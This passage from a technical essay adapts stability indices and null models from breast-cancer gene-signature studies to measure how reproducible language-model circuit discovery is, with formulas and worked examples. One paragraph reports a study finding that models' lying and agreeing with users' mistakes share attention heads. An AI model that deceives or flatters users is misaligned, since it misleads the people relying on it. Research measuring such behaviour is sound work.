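*The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability* (Haury, Gestraud and Vert, 2011) compared eight ways of choosing genes on four breast-cancer data sets. Lists from two non-overlapping halves of one data set agreed about as poorly as lists from different data sets. If differences between hospitals or protocols had been the main cause, the halves should have agreed better. Lists from subsets that shared many patients agreed much more, but Haury and colleagues warn against relying on that comparison. Using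 non-overlapping halves also has a drawback, because each half gives a noisier list than the full data set would.

### Different genes, similar predictions

Kim's result suggests that the lists might be interchangeable for a doctor, who needs the prediction but not the gene names. Fan, Oh and colleagues had already tested this in *Concordance among Gene-Expression–Based Predictors for Breast Cancer* (2006) by applying five published predictors to the same 295 patients. Two of them, the 70-gene signature and the recurrence score, share one gene but put 239 of the 295 patients (81%) in the same risk group. Fan and colleagues conclude that gene overlap is a poor measure of reproducibility and that researchers should compare how predictors classify individual patients.

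Agreement between predictions also needs to be corrected for chance. Both predictors assigned more than 60% of the patients to the high-risk group, so two unrelated predictors with the same proportions would have agreed on 53% of them. The observed agreement of 81% covers about 60% of the distance from there to perfect agreement, which is still substantial. *A comprehensive analysis of prognostic signatures* gives another reason for caution. It compared nine signatures and found similar overall accuracy, but half the tumours received at least one prediction that conflicted with the others. With nine signatures, however, that much conflict would arise even if each one independently differed from the majority on only 7 or 8% of tumours.

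Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, found that gene signatures with no plausible connection to cancer can still be associated with survival. One signature for the effect of laughter after a meal and another for social defeat in mice were both significantly associated with survival in 295 patients. They also compared each of 47 published breast-cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Twenty-eight of the 47 did not predict survival significantly better than random genes, and 11 did worse than the median random set. Over 90% of the random sets with more than 100 genes were significant predictors of survival.

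Venet and colleagues attribute the signatures' association with survival to cell division. Fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, and growth changes the activity of a huge number of genes. The researchers built an index of proliferation from genes whose activity rises and falls with a known marker of dividing cells in healthy tissue. This index correlated with 58% of the genes on the chip, and adjusting for it removed almost all of the association with survival. They compare this to television sets and life expectancy, which rise together because both increase with a country's wealth. A signature can therefore predict well and replicate well while revealing little about the mechanism its discoverers had in mind.

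*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* raises three objections. The effects of the unrelated signatures were small, Venet and colleagues tested them on only one group of patients, and they counted associations in either direction, whereas a biological theory predicts one. Counting only the predicted direction would cut the number of accidental successes by half, or by three-quarters for some signatures. But 77% of the random sets in one large collection were significant, and a quarter of that is 19%, still far above the 5% that the test is supposed to allow. The laughter and mouse examples were tested on only one group, but the wider finding also held in a second, where about half of nearly 1,900 gene sets from across biomedicine predicted survival.

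The control that Venet and colleagues introduced applies directly to circuits. An analyst can test whether a circuit is more faithful than random circuits of the same size, in addition to testing whether it is faithful at all. This comparison matters most for large circuits, because a large random selection is more likely to include something that works.

### Stable lists can be wrong

Haury and colleagues measured both accuracy and stability, and found that the two did not go together. Their measure of accuracy was the probability that a classifier ranks a patient whose cancer returned above one whose cancer did not, so guessing scores 0.5. With 100-gene lists and the simplest classifier, genes chosen by a t-test (a standard comparison of two group averages) scored 0.66, and genes chosen at random scored 0.62. No selection method was significantly better than random choice.

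Two of the methods, relative entropy and the Bhattacharyya distance, produced lists that were more stable than random ones but less accurate. Both look for genes whose activity is distributed differently in the two groups of patients. They kept picking genes with low activity and a few extreme readings, because a single outlier in one group was enough to give a high score. The same genes therefore came back each time, though they had little to do with the disease. A circuit method could fail in the same way if it favoured units whose output is large on every prompt. Running it on an unrelated task would reveal this, because it would select the same units again.

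Instability also has more than one meaning. The lasso, a regression method designed to avoid redundant variables, gave unstable lists in these tests. When several genes carry the same information, it tends to keep one and drop the rest, and small changes in the data can change which one it keeps. ACDC treats interchangeable edges in a similar way. Some researchers have hoped to avoid the effect of such substitutions by comparing biological functions instead of gene names. Abraham, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2010), for instance, worked with groups of genes in *Prediction of breast cancer prognosis using gene set statistics provides signature stability*. But when Haury and colleagues compared the functions over-represented in their lists, stability followed much the same pattern as for the genes. Only the simple methods that score one gene at a time gave functional profiles significantly more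 stable than those of random lists.

### From unstable lists to stability indices

Once researchers knew that gene lists varied, they needed to measure how much. Machine-learning researchers had taken up the question separately, because any automatic choice among many variables can change with the training data. In 2002, before the dispute over breast-cancer signatures had taken shape, Dunne, Cunningham and Azuaje proposed measuring the share of all variables that two runs either both select or both leave out. Kalousis, Prados and Hilario, in 2005 and in a longer 2007 study, used the Jaccard index to compare selected sets and correlations to compare rankings and weights. In 2006, Davis and colleagues, who worked on gene signatures, proposed scoring a method by how often its chosen genes reappeared across resampled data, minus a penalty for long lists.

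That penalty roughly addressed a problem that Kuncheva tackled directly in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (2007). Kuncheva generated ten random orderings of a set of variables and applied the existing measures to the first $k$ of each. The Jaccard index rose steadily with $k$, as it does for random circuits. Dunne and colleagues' measure was high for both small and large $k$. Kuncheva's index stayed near zero for every $k$ because it subtracts the overlap expected by chance.

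The index was meant to help decide whether to combine the rankings from several runs or use the single best run. On most of ten data sets, combining them worked better when the index was at least 0.5, and the best run was usually better when it was lower. Kuncheva calls the experiment exploratory, so it gives little reason to use 0.5 as a threshold for circuits. On a data set of spam e-mails, averaging 100 evaluations instead of 10 at each step of the selection made the selected variables more stable, which means that some of the instability came from noisy scores and could be removed with more computation.

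### Where circuits differ from genes

Cancer researchers could not easily enlarge their samples, because each additional patient meant another tumour sample and years of follow-up. Prompts are much easier to obtain, since a template and a list of names can produce tens of thousands of them. An analyst can therefore make the sampling noise negligible and check whether the circuits still differ. If they do, small sample size does not explain the difference. However, more prompts from one template only make the result for that template more precise, much as studying more patients from one hospital reveals little about patients elsewhere.

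Circuit analysts can also intervene on the model, whereas the signature studies could only observe which genes were active in tumours that spread. Activation patching changes a component's activation directly, so a component that merely varies with the real cause scores zero if nothing downstream uses it. This removes the kind of confounding that Venet and colleagues found, at least when the analyst patches exactly rather than estimating the effect from gradients. When many edges have nearly equal effects, though, keeping only the top $k$ is still as arbitrary as choosing the 70 genes was.

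Circuits ought to be more stable than gene lists, because all runs of a circuit study examine the same fixed weights, whereas every patient has a different body. Ein-Dor and colleagues suggest that patients who look alike clinically may belong to hidden subgroups, each with its own master gene. A gene's rank would then depend on how many members of its subgroup happened to be in the sample. But prompt wordings could form similar subgroups within a single network, since Franco and colleagues traced prompt-specific circuits.

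Gene-list research and circuit research differ most in what people want from the result. A doctor can use either of two signatures that share only one gene, provided both classify patients correctly, so Fan and colleagues could set gene overlap aside. Ein-Dor and colleagues distinguished this use from the search for genes that drive metastasis, and warned that a gene on a prognostic list is not necessarily important in the disease. Circuit research usually looks for causes too. The claim that head 9.9 copies the name to the output is about that particular head, so finding a different circuit with equal faithfulness does not confirm it.

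## How do chance-corrected stability indices work?

Chance-corrected indices put circuits of every size on one scale, where randomly selected circuits score zero on average and identical circuits score one. Kuncheva's index does this for two sets of equal size. Much of the later work in feature selection, the branch of machine learning that picks useful input variables, has been an attempt to extend it to sets of different sizes.

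### The Kuncheva index

Suppose two circuits contain $k$ components each, out of a universe of $d$, and share $r$ of them. Kuncheva's index has the form

$$\frac{\text{observed overlap}-\text{expected overlap}}{\text{maximum overlap}-\text{expected overlap}}.$$

The numerator is the amount by which the overlap exceeds chance, and the denominator is the largest amount by which it could. The maximum overlap is $k$, when the circuits are identical. For random circuits, $r$ follows the hypergeometric distribution (the one for draws without replacement),

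$$P(r)=\frac{\binom{k}{r}\binom{d-k}{k-r}}{\binom{d}{k}},$$

whose mean is the expected overlap of $k^2/d$ found earlier. Putting both values into the general form gives

$$K=\frac{r-k^2/d}{k-k^2/d}=\frac{rd-k^2}{k(d-k)}.$$

In the earlier example of two five-head circuits that share three of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, chance would produce an overlap of 0.17 heads on average. The index is 0.59, while J is 0.43.

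Dividing the numerator and denominator by $k$ makes the formula easier to read:

$$K=\frac{r/k-k/d}{1-k/d}.$$

Here $r/k$ is the share of each circuit that the other also contains, and $k/d$ is the share expected by chance. The index subtracts the chance share and rescales the result so that identical circuits still score 1.

Negative values mean less overlap than expected by chance. If two circuits share nothing, the index is $-k/(d-k)$, which reaches −1 only when each circuit is half of the universe. Two circuits of 200 edges with none in common score −0.006, so for sparse circuits the index barely distinguishes chance overlap from no overlap.

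### Circuits of different sizes

Kuncheva's formula does not apply when runs return different numbers of components, as happens when an analyst selects components by a threshold or by a target level of faithfulness. The expected overlap between circuits of sizes $k_1$ and $k_2$ is still $k_1k_2/d$, but it is unclear which overlap should score the maximum of 1, because two circuits of different sizes can never be identical.

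Wald and colleagues chose the largest overlap that the sizes allow, which is the size of the smaller circuit. A small circuit that lies entirely inside a large one then gets a perfect score. Lustgarten and colleagues had earlier divided by the whole range of possible overlaps:

$$L=\frac{r-k_1k_2/d}{\min(k_1,k_2)-\max(0,\,k_1+k_2-d)}.$$

The second term in the denominator is the smallest possible overlap, which is above zero only when the two circuits' sizes add up to more than the size of the universe. This index is zero on average for random circuits and always lies between −1 and 1. Identical circuits score below 1. If they each take up at most half of the universe, they score $1-k/d$, which is 0.93 for 10 of 144 heads and 0.50 for 72 of 144.

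A worse problem is that Lustgarten's index gives a five-head circuit inside a ten-head circuit a score of 0.93, exactly the same as two identical ten-head circuits. In a large universe, the chance terms nearly vanish and the index approaches the overlap coefficient, $r/\min(k_1,k_2)$. The earlier case of 20 edges inside a circuit of 100, where J is 0.2, then scores 0.997.

Another solution is to write each circuit as a list of $d$ zeros and ones, with a one for every selected component, and to calculate the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two lists:

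$$\rho=\frac{r-k_1k_2/d}{\sqrt{k_1(1-k_1/d)\;k_2(1-k_2/d)}}.$$

When the selected sets are the same size, this is the Kuncheva index. Nogueira and Brown (2016), in *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection*, found that it had all the properties they then considered necessary. Bommert, Rahnenführer and Lang (2017), in *A Multicriteria Approach to Find Predictive and Sparse Models*, also preferred it after comparing many indices on three cancer data sets, using 12,000 combinations of method and settings on each data set.

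### Five requirements

By 2018, researchers had proposed at least 15 stability measures. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, warn that having so many options may lead researchers to pick whichever measure makes their method look most stable. They set out five requirements for a stability measure and checked all 15 against them. The table shows their results for three.

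| Requirement | Jaccard | Kuncheva | Lustgarten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully defined: works for circuits of any sizes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strictly monotonic: falls as the selection of components varies more between runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bounded: has limits that don't depend on $k$ or $d$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum: reaches its highest value when all circuits are identical, and only then | Yes | Yes | No |
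| Corrected for chance: has a constant expected value under random selection | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the 15 measures met all five requirements, so Nogueira and colleagues built one that would.

### Nogueira's measure

Their measure, Φ, starts from a table of zeros and ones with a row for each of the $M$ runs and a column for each of the $d$ components. The average of column $f$ is the component's selection frequency, $\hat p_f$. If every run selects a component, or none does, the runs agree about it completely. They disagree most when half of them select it. The sample variance of the column captures this:

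$$s_f^2=\frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p_f(1-\hat p_f).$$

Φ compares the average of these variances with the value expected from random selection. If $\bar k$ is the mean circuit size, a randomly selected component has a chance of $\bar k/d$ of appearing in a run, and so

$$\Phi=1-\frac{\frac1d\sum_{f=1}^{d}s_f^2}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)}.$$

Suppose an analyst applies a discovery method to four paraphrases of a prompt set and keeps the top 10 of 144 heads each time. Six heads appear in all four runs, four heads appear in two runs each, and eight heads appear in one run each. This gives 24 + 8 + 8 = 40 selections, or ten per run.

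| Runs that select the head | Number of heads | Selection frequency | Variance of each | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 126 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total of 3.33, divided by 144 heads, gives a mean variance of 0.0231. Random selection would give (10/144)(134/144) = 0.0646. Therefore

$$\Phi=1-\frac{0.0231}{0.0646}=0.64.$$

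The mean Jaccard index can't be calculated from this table, because it also depends on which runs share the four heads. If a different pair of runs shares each head, those four pairs have seven heads in common (J = 7/13) and the other two pairs have six (J = 6/14), for a mean of 0.50. If the same two runs share all four heads, their circuits are identical and the other five pairs have six heads in common, which raises the mean to 0.52, although Φ is 0.64 in both cases.

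The example also casts doubt on one entry in the table of requirements. Nogueira and colleagues define strict monotonicity in terms of the selection variances, which are the same in both arrangements, yet mean J differs. J does rise with the overlap of each pair, as they argue, but it rises faster at high overlaps than at low ones, so its average over many pairs is not a function of the variances. Under their definition, the Jaccard index therefore fails this requirement as well as the correction for chance.

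Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown's *How to Measure the Stability of Feature Selection* provides a few lines of Python and Matlab code for calculating Φ. Python's NumPy library divides by $M$ by default when it computes a variance, but Φ requires division by $M-1$. With four runs, using NumPy's default would raise Φ from 0.64 to 0.73. For R, RDocumentation's *stabm* (2023) lists both a Nogueira function and a Phi function. The Nogueira function computes Φ, while the Phi function computes the phi coefficient, which is Pearson's correlation for zeros and ones.

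### Why Φ equals the mean Kuncheva index

Φ uses the columns of the table, while the Kuncheva index compares pairs of rows. When all circuits have the same size, the two give the same result, and a counting argument explains why. If $m$ of the $M$ runs select a component, it belongs to the overlap of $m(m-1)$ of the $M(M-1)$ ordered pairs of runs. Its contribution to the mean overlap is therefore

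$$\frac{m(m-1)}{M(M-1)}=\hat p_f-s_f^2.$$

Adding this up over all components gives the mean overlap between runs:

$$\bar r=\bar k-\sum_{f=1}^{d}s_f^2.$$

In the example, this is 10 − 3.33 = 6.67 heads, the same as the average of four overlaps of seven and two of six. If all circuits have size $k$, the mean Kuncheva index is

$$\frac{\bar r-k^2/d}{k-k^2/d}=\frac{k-\sum s_f^2-k^2/d}{k-k^2/d}=1-\frac{\sum s_f^2}{k(1-k/d)}=\Phi.$$

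With a hundred runs, one pass over the columns replaces 4,950 comparisons between pairs.

The derivation also shows that, for a fixed circuit size, Φ depends only on the mean overlap, which limits what it can distinguish. The three invented sets of a hundred runs described earlier all had a mean J of about 0.5. With 30 edges chosen from 32,491, Φ is 0.49 when the runs split evenly between two unrelated circuits, and 0.67 both when they share a fixed core of 20 edges and when they draw at random from a pool of 45. Unlike mean J, Φ separates the split from the other two cases, but it doesn't distinguish the core from the pool.

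### The link to agreement between raters

Statisticians had met the same problem in another form. Suppose several doctors each sort the same patients into categories, and a hospital wants to know how far they agree beyond chance. Fleiss' kappa, published in 1971, answers this with

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-\bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e},$$

where $\bar P$ is the average share of pairs of doctors who agree about a patient, and $\bar P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Nogueira and colleagues prove that if the runs are the doctors, the components are the patients and the categories are "selected" and "not selected", then kappa is exactly Φ.

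In the four-run example, two runs agree about a head 95.4% of the time on average, mostly because neither selects it. Chance alone would produce 87.1% agreement, so the runs exceed chance by 8.3 points out of a possible 12.9, which again gives 0.64. Φ therefore counts the shared absences that J ignores, but removes the agreement expected by chance.

### How much the correction changes

For two circuits of equal size, any J can be converted to the corrected value by first turning it into a share of components:

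$$K=\frac{\frac{2J}{1+J}-\frac kd}{1-\frac kd}.$$

The table applies this to two values of J, treating the overlap as continuous. The uncorrected share $r/k$ is 0.67 at J = 0.5 and 0.50 at J = 0.33.

| Circuit | $k/d$ | Corrected value at J = 0.5 | Corrected value at J = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 32,491 edges | 0.006 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 10 of 144 heads | 0.069 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 of 32,491 edges | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
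| 72 of 144 heads | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |

For sparse edge circuits, the chance correction barely matters and the index is practically $r/k$. The two differ by at most $k/(d-k)$ when the circuit takes up no more than half of the universe. This bound is about 0.02 for a circuit with 2% of the edges, the upper end of what Hanna and colleagues aim for. Switching from J to the Kuncheva index for such a circuit still raises a score of 0.50 to 0.66, but nearly all of that rise comes from replacing the size of the union with $k$ in the denominator, not from correcting for chance.

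Head circuits need the correction because there are few heads and circuits often include a sizeable share of them. Two 72-head circuits with a J of 0.5 share 48 heads, 36 of which are expected by chance. Large edge circuits also need it, because they include a sizeable share of the edges. The size of the correction also depends on which components the universe includes.

In research on feature selection, Bommert and colleagues concluded that how a measure assesses stability depends most on whether it corrects for chance, or at least for large selections. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* compares several indices on all 16,384 possible pairs of selections from seven features. The only index without a chance correction behaved very differently from the others. This is expected when selections often include about half of the available features.

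### Confidence intervals

A value of Φ from a handful of runs is an estimate of what the method would show over many more. Because Φ is a form of Fleiss' kappa, Nogueira and colleagues could adopt a variance formula that Gwet had derived for kappa in 2008. It simplifies when all circuits have the same size. Let $t_i$ be the sum of the selection frequencies of the components in run $i$, which is high when the run picked the same components as most other runs. Then

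$$v=\frac{4}{M^2\,[k(1-k/d)]^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(t_i-\bar t)^2,$$

and an approximate 95% confidence interval is $\Phi\pm1.96\sqrt v$. The interval is wide when some runs are typical and others are odd.

Nogueira and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated selections from 100 features, with true stabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. With 100 runs, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value between 93.8% and 94.3% of the time. They also report good coverage for fairly small numbers of runs.

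Four runs are too few for this interval to be reliable, however. Suppose that in the worked example the four heads that appear twice fall in runs 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1. Every run then has the same $t_i$ of 7.5, so the variance is zero and the interval is the single point 0.64. If all four heads fall in runs 1 and 2 instead, the interval is 0.54 to 0.75. Four paraphrases cannot determine a method's stability exactly, so with this few runs it is better to report the overlaps themselves.

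The formula also treats each run as an independent draw from the same source. When the runs come from resampling one prompt set, the interval reflects only how much the method's results vary when that set is resampled. To get an interval that covers variation across paraphrases, the analyst needs many paraphrases, ideally not picked by hand.

### Comparing two methods

To test whether two discovery methods are equally stable, Nogueira and colleagues divide the difference by its standard error:

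$$T=\frac{\hat\Phi_2-\hat\Phi_1}{\sqrt{v_1+v_2}}.$$

A value of T beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In one of their simulations, with true stabilities of 0.80 and 0.75 and 1,000 runs per method, the median absolute value of T was 3.8, so the test usually detected the difference. Since T grows with the square root of the number of runs, I calculate that the median would fall to 1.2 with 100 runs per method, and the test would miss the difference about four times in five. A stability gap of 0.05 between two circuit methods is therefore weak evidence of a real difference unless each method has many runs.

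The formula assumes that the two sets of runs are independent. Circuit researchers would normally give both methods the same prompt sets, so an unusual set may make both circuits atypical. The standard error is then too large and the test too cautious. Resampling the prompt sets and recomputing the difference each time would keep the pairing.

*Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (Jiang, Haiminen and colleagues, 2020) uses bootstrap intervals to compare methods for selecting microbes that predict a health outcome. But resampling a small number of runs inflates Φ, because the same run can be drawn twice and agrees perfectly with its copy. For circuits of equal size, Φ rises on average by $(1-\Phi)/M$, or 0.09 in the four-run example.

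Jiang and colleagues also checked whether Φ tracks correct selection by simulating 17,600 data sets in which only six features had a real effect. Φ fell as the share of wrongly selected features rose, while prediction error showed no clear relationship with that share. Random forests, which average many decision trees, predicted best in the hardest settings but missed the most real features, sometimes all six. The link between Φ and wrong selections is encouraging for anyone who uses low stability as a warning sign, but a method can still return the same wrong components every time, as Haury and colleagues found with two methods on the breast-cancer data.

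Two settings of one method can also predict equally well but differ greatly in stability. Nogueira and colleagues simulated 50 relevant features that were strongly correlated with each other and 50 irrelevant ones. They selected features with the elastic net, a form of regression that tends to keep or drop correlated variables together. Changing the strength of its penalty raised Φ from 0.34 to 0.98 while the error rate stayed at 14%. The more stable setting selected all 50 relevant features in all 100 resampled data sets. Circuit researchers could use Φ in the same way to choose between settings with equal faithfulness.

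### Where Φ falls short

Φ accepts circuits of different sizes, but its correction for chance is then only approximate. Nogueira and colleagues illustrate random selection with two runs that pick one and two features out of three. There are nine equally likely outcomes, and Φ averages −0.11 over them instead of zero. More generally, if $V$ is the sample variance of the circuit sizes, I find that the expected value under random selection is

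$$E[\Phi]=-\frac{V}{M\,\bar k\,(d-\bar k)}.$$

The expected value of Φ under random selection is −0.32 for two runs that return 20 and 100 of 144 heads, which is a serious error. For a hundred runs, half of each size, it is −0.003, so the problem affects small studies whose circuits differ greatly in size. The mean Pearson correlation has an expected value of exactly zero in these cases, but it is undefined if even one run returns an empty circuit. Φ is undefined only if every run is empty or every run selects all the candidate components.

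Φ also does not distinguish nested circuits, where one contains the other, from circuits that each have edges the other lacks. In a universe of 32,491 edges, Φ is 0.33 both for a 20-edge circuit inside a 100-edge circuit and for two 60-edge circuits that share 20 edges. Pearson's correlation is 0.45 for the nested pair and 0.33 for the other. An older index that also goes by Nogueira's name can give nested circuits a perfect score, so readers may want to check which formula a paper uses.

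Large circuits have more influence on Φ than small ones. If two runs return the same 1,000 edges and two more return 10 edges each, with no other overlap, Φ is 0.32. If instead the two small circuits are identical and the two large ones share no edges, Φ drops to −0.01, although mean J is 0.17 in both cases. Pooling circuits as uneven in size as Mahale's, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, would mostly measure the stability of the largest.

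The most developed criticism, from Hamer and Dupont's *An Importance Weighted Feature Selection Stability Measure* (2021), is that Φ treats every selected feature alike. In one of their experiments, each run selected about 20 features and Φ was 0.72. But the 15 most frequently selected features carried only about a quarter of the total importance in the resulting predictive models, and features that changed from run to run carried most of it. Hamer and Dupont's alternative scales the importances in each run to sum to the mean number of selected features, then counts a shared feature by the smaller of its two importances. It corrects for chance as Kuncheva's index does, and gave 0.21 on the same runs.

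The same thing could happen with circuits, because patching gives every component a score that can serve as its importance. In the worked example, suppose the six heads found in every run share 90% of the total score equally, and the other four heads in each run share the rest equally. Hamer and Dupont's index is then 0.91. If the six heads share only 30%, the index is 0.39. Φ is 0.64 in both cases, so it could understate or overstate how much of the measured effect is stable.

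For a top-$k$ cut, understatement seems more likely to me because the components that drop in and out are usually those near the cut, which have the lowest scores in the circuit. Hamer and Dupont expect the opposite pattern mainly when someone tunes a method for stability and accuracy together. A weighted index also depends on the quality of the scores, which edge attribution patching can estimate poorly. Reporting it beside Φ would show whether the unstable components matter much, without letting a few large scores determine the whole result.

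Hamer and Dupont also object to how Φ treats groups of features that carry nearly the same information. They simulated data with five such groups and used a method that selects or drops each group as a whole. Φ rose as they added features to the groups, although the selected information stayed the same. For example, if a method always selects the five groups along with 35 other features that are new each time, and there are many features to choose from, Φ is about 0.13 when each group has one feature and 0.59 when each has ten.

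Edge circuits contain groups of this kind, since one unit can have three edges to the same head, for its query, key and value. If a method tends to select all three together, a stable connection counts three times. Comparing Φ for edges with Φ for heads would show whether such groups inflate the result. If a method instead picks one member of a group and the choice varies, Φ falls even if the members are interchangeable. Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues (2019), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations*, extended Φ to count such substitutes as partial agreement.

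## What should count as chance overlap between circuits?

A null model describes random selection, and an analyst compares the observed overlap between circuits with the overlap it predicts. Φ and the Kuncheva index assume a null model in which every component is equally likely to be picked, but a discovery method may favour MLP blocks or late layers whatever the task. The same overlap can therefore be far above chance under one null model and roughly at chance under another.

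### The uniform null and the hypergeometric test

The simplest null model draws each circuit's edges uniformly from the whole graph. Hanna and colleagues used it to test the overlaps between their ten tasks. For circuits with $a$ and $b$ edges out of $d$, the test adds up the hypergeometric probabilities of every overlap at least as large as the observed $r$:

$$p=\sum_{i=r}^{\min(a,b)}\frac{\binom{b}{i}\binom{d-b}{a-i}}{\binom{d}{a}}.$$

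Nearly all the overlaps were significantly higher than chance, although the median J was only 0.11. Sparse circuits pass this test easily. Two random circuits of 200 edges in GPT-2 small share four or more edges less than 4% of the time, so four shared edges are significant at the 5% level, even though J is 0.01 and each circuit lacks 98% of the other's edges.

A small p-value only rules out uniform selection, which does not realistically describe how these methods choose edges. Méloux and colleagues list the 50 edges that appeared most often in their GPT-2 small circuits for the later-year task. Of these, 23 connect one MLP block to another, compared with only 66 of the model's 32,491 edges. Any two circuits found by a method that selects MLP-to-MLP edges this disproportionately will share more edges than uniform selection predicts.

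Hanna and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models. Every circuit contained all the MLP blocks, and most of the edges common to all tasks ran between them. When they excluded this "MLP backbone", the circuits shrank to half their size or less, but the median J fell only from 0.11 to 0.10, so a small overlap remained outside the backbone. The excluded edges cannot all have been common to every circuit, because if such edges had made up half of each circuit, no pair could have had a J below 0.33.

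For dense circuits, comparing against even the uniform null can change how we interpret a result. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) compares pairs of subgraphs for the same task. On indirect object identification, the two subgraphs contain 68% and 73% of the model's nodes and have a node-level J of 0.64. Random subgraphs of those sizes would have a J of about 0.54, so size accounts for most of the apparent agreement.

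### Which components belong in the universe?

Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits for the later-year task by varying both the data and the method's settings. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, so an analyst could reasonably wonder whether the other 32,027 belong in a calculation of chance. Two 100-edge circuits that share 33 edges would have a J of 0.20.

| Universe | Overlap expected by chance | Kuncheva index |
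|---|---|---|
| All 32,491 edges | 0.3 edges | 0.33 |
| The 464 edges ever selected | 21.6 edges | 0.15 |

The overlap is significant in both universes, since 33 edges is about three standard deviations above the mean even in the smaller one. But the index falls by more than half. It would reach zero in a universe of $k^2/r$ edges, or about 303.

The choice of universe determines what the index measures. With all the edges, it measures how much better the method does than blind selection, and the method gets credit for avoiding the same 32,027 edges every time. It deserves that credit because random circuits would not have avoided them. The reported selection frequencies imply that the circuits had at least 40 edges on average, and 330 random circuits of that size would have included about 11,000 different edges. With the 464, the index measures whether the method chooses consistently among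 edges that are plausible for this task. In the earlier example of 30 edges drawn at random from a fixed pool of 45, Φ is 0.67 on the full graph but averages zero within the pool.

The smaller universe has a serious flaw, because the analyst defines it after seeing which edges the runs selected. With only two runs of equal size, the set of edges ever selected is their union, which has $2k-r$ members. Substituting this for $d$ in Kuncheva's formula gives

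$$K=-\frac{k-r}{k}.$$

The result is never positive. Two 100-edge circuits that share 90 edges would score −0.10, and the score for two identical circuits would be undefined. The distortion shrinks with more runs, but the universe may also grow, so the index depends on the number of runs. The 464 edges also come from many settings of the method, so they don't represent the range of any single setting.

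For a headline figure, the full universe is more defensible because the analyst can fix it in advance. A smaller one is reasonable if it comes from a rule that does not depend on the selections being compared. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use such a rule for learned features in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Their dictionary has 425,984 features, but a feature gets a nonzero score only if its activity differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, which happens for about 10,700 to 31,100 features per example. They select the top 10% of the scored features and draw random controls from features with a score on at least one training example. Each circuit makes up less than 1% of the whole dictionary, so using the dictionary as the universe would almost eliminate the correction for chance. Another way to get a smaller universe is to find the plausible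 edges on one set of prompts and measure stability on a separate set.

### Matching the null on type and layer

A stricter null keeps the full universe but gives random circuits some of the real circuits' properties. Neuroscientists use such nulls to study connectomes, the wiring diagrams of nervous systems. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) compares a real connectome with shuffled versions that preserve how its classes of cells connect. If the shuffled versions reproduce a property, how the classes connect is enough to explain it. Otherwise, the explanation requires the finer placement of connections within the classes.

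The choice of what a null preserves can reverse a conclusion. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, examine methods that highlight the parts of a DNA sequence a model relies on. Researchers check whether the highlighted stretch overlaps a known binding site. The site usually lies near the middle of the sequence because researchers crop the sequence around it. For two proteins, the overlap was 1.4 and 1.5 times chance under a null that placed sites uniformly, but 0.7 and 0.8 times chance under a null that placed them near the middle, as in the real data. Han and Kim read the original overlaps off a published figure, so the ratios are approximate.

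For circuits, the analyst can divide the components into groups, such as the heads of each layer, and let the random circuits take the same number from each group as the real ones did. If group $g$ has $d_g$ components and the two circuits contain $a_g$ and $b_g$ of them, the expected overlap is

$$E[r]=\sum_g\frac{a_g b_g}{d_g}.$$

Chance overlap can be computed by choosing heads at random from the whole model, or by fixing how many heads each circuit has in each group, such as a layer, and choosing at random within the groups. When two circuits are spread across the groups in the same proportions, the second method gives an expected overlap at least as large as the first. Suppose two circuits of 15 heads each come from a model with 26 layers of eight heads. Choosing from the whole model gives an expected overlap of 1.1 heads. If both circuits lie entirely in the same four layers, spread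 about evenly, choosing within layers gives about seven.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies a null of this kind to the heads that matter most for two behaviours, lying and agreeing with a user's mistakes. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads are the same for both. Shuffling the heads within each layer 10,000 times gave a p-value below 0.0001, as did the same test in seven other models. The two behaviours therefore share more heads than their use of the same layers would explain. However, the paper's figure of 12 times chance is relative to the 1.1 shared heads expected if heads were drawn uniformly from the whole model, so it doesn't show how much of the overlap is due to the layers.

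A null model can also match the real circuits too closely. Each layer has only one MLP block, so a null that preserves both layer and type must select the same MLP blocks as the real circuits. The MLP overlap then always equals the value expected under the null, and the comparison tests only the attention heads. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, a study of nervous systems, illustrates a sensible division.

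Some controls in this 2026 study fix the first and last connection on every route from sensory to motor cells and shuffle the routes in between, because the comparison is about those routes.

### Li and Subramani's test across tasks

Li and Subramani used the circuits of other tasks as a more direct baseline. They studied five models with two to four billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored the model's components and kept the top 10%. The components were attention heads and MLP blocks in one analysis and individual MLP neurons in another. The scoring methods were EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with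 one calculated under modified rules.

A task's consensus circuit $S$ contains every component that appears in at least half of the per-example circuits $C_i$. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to it:

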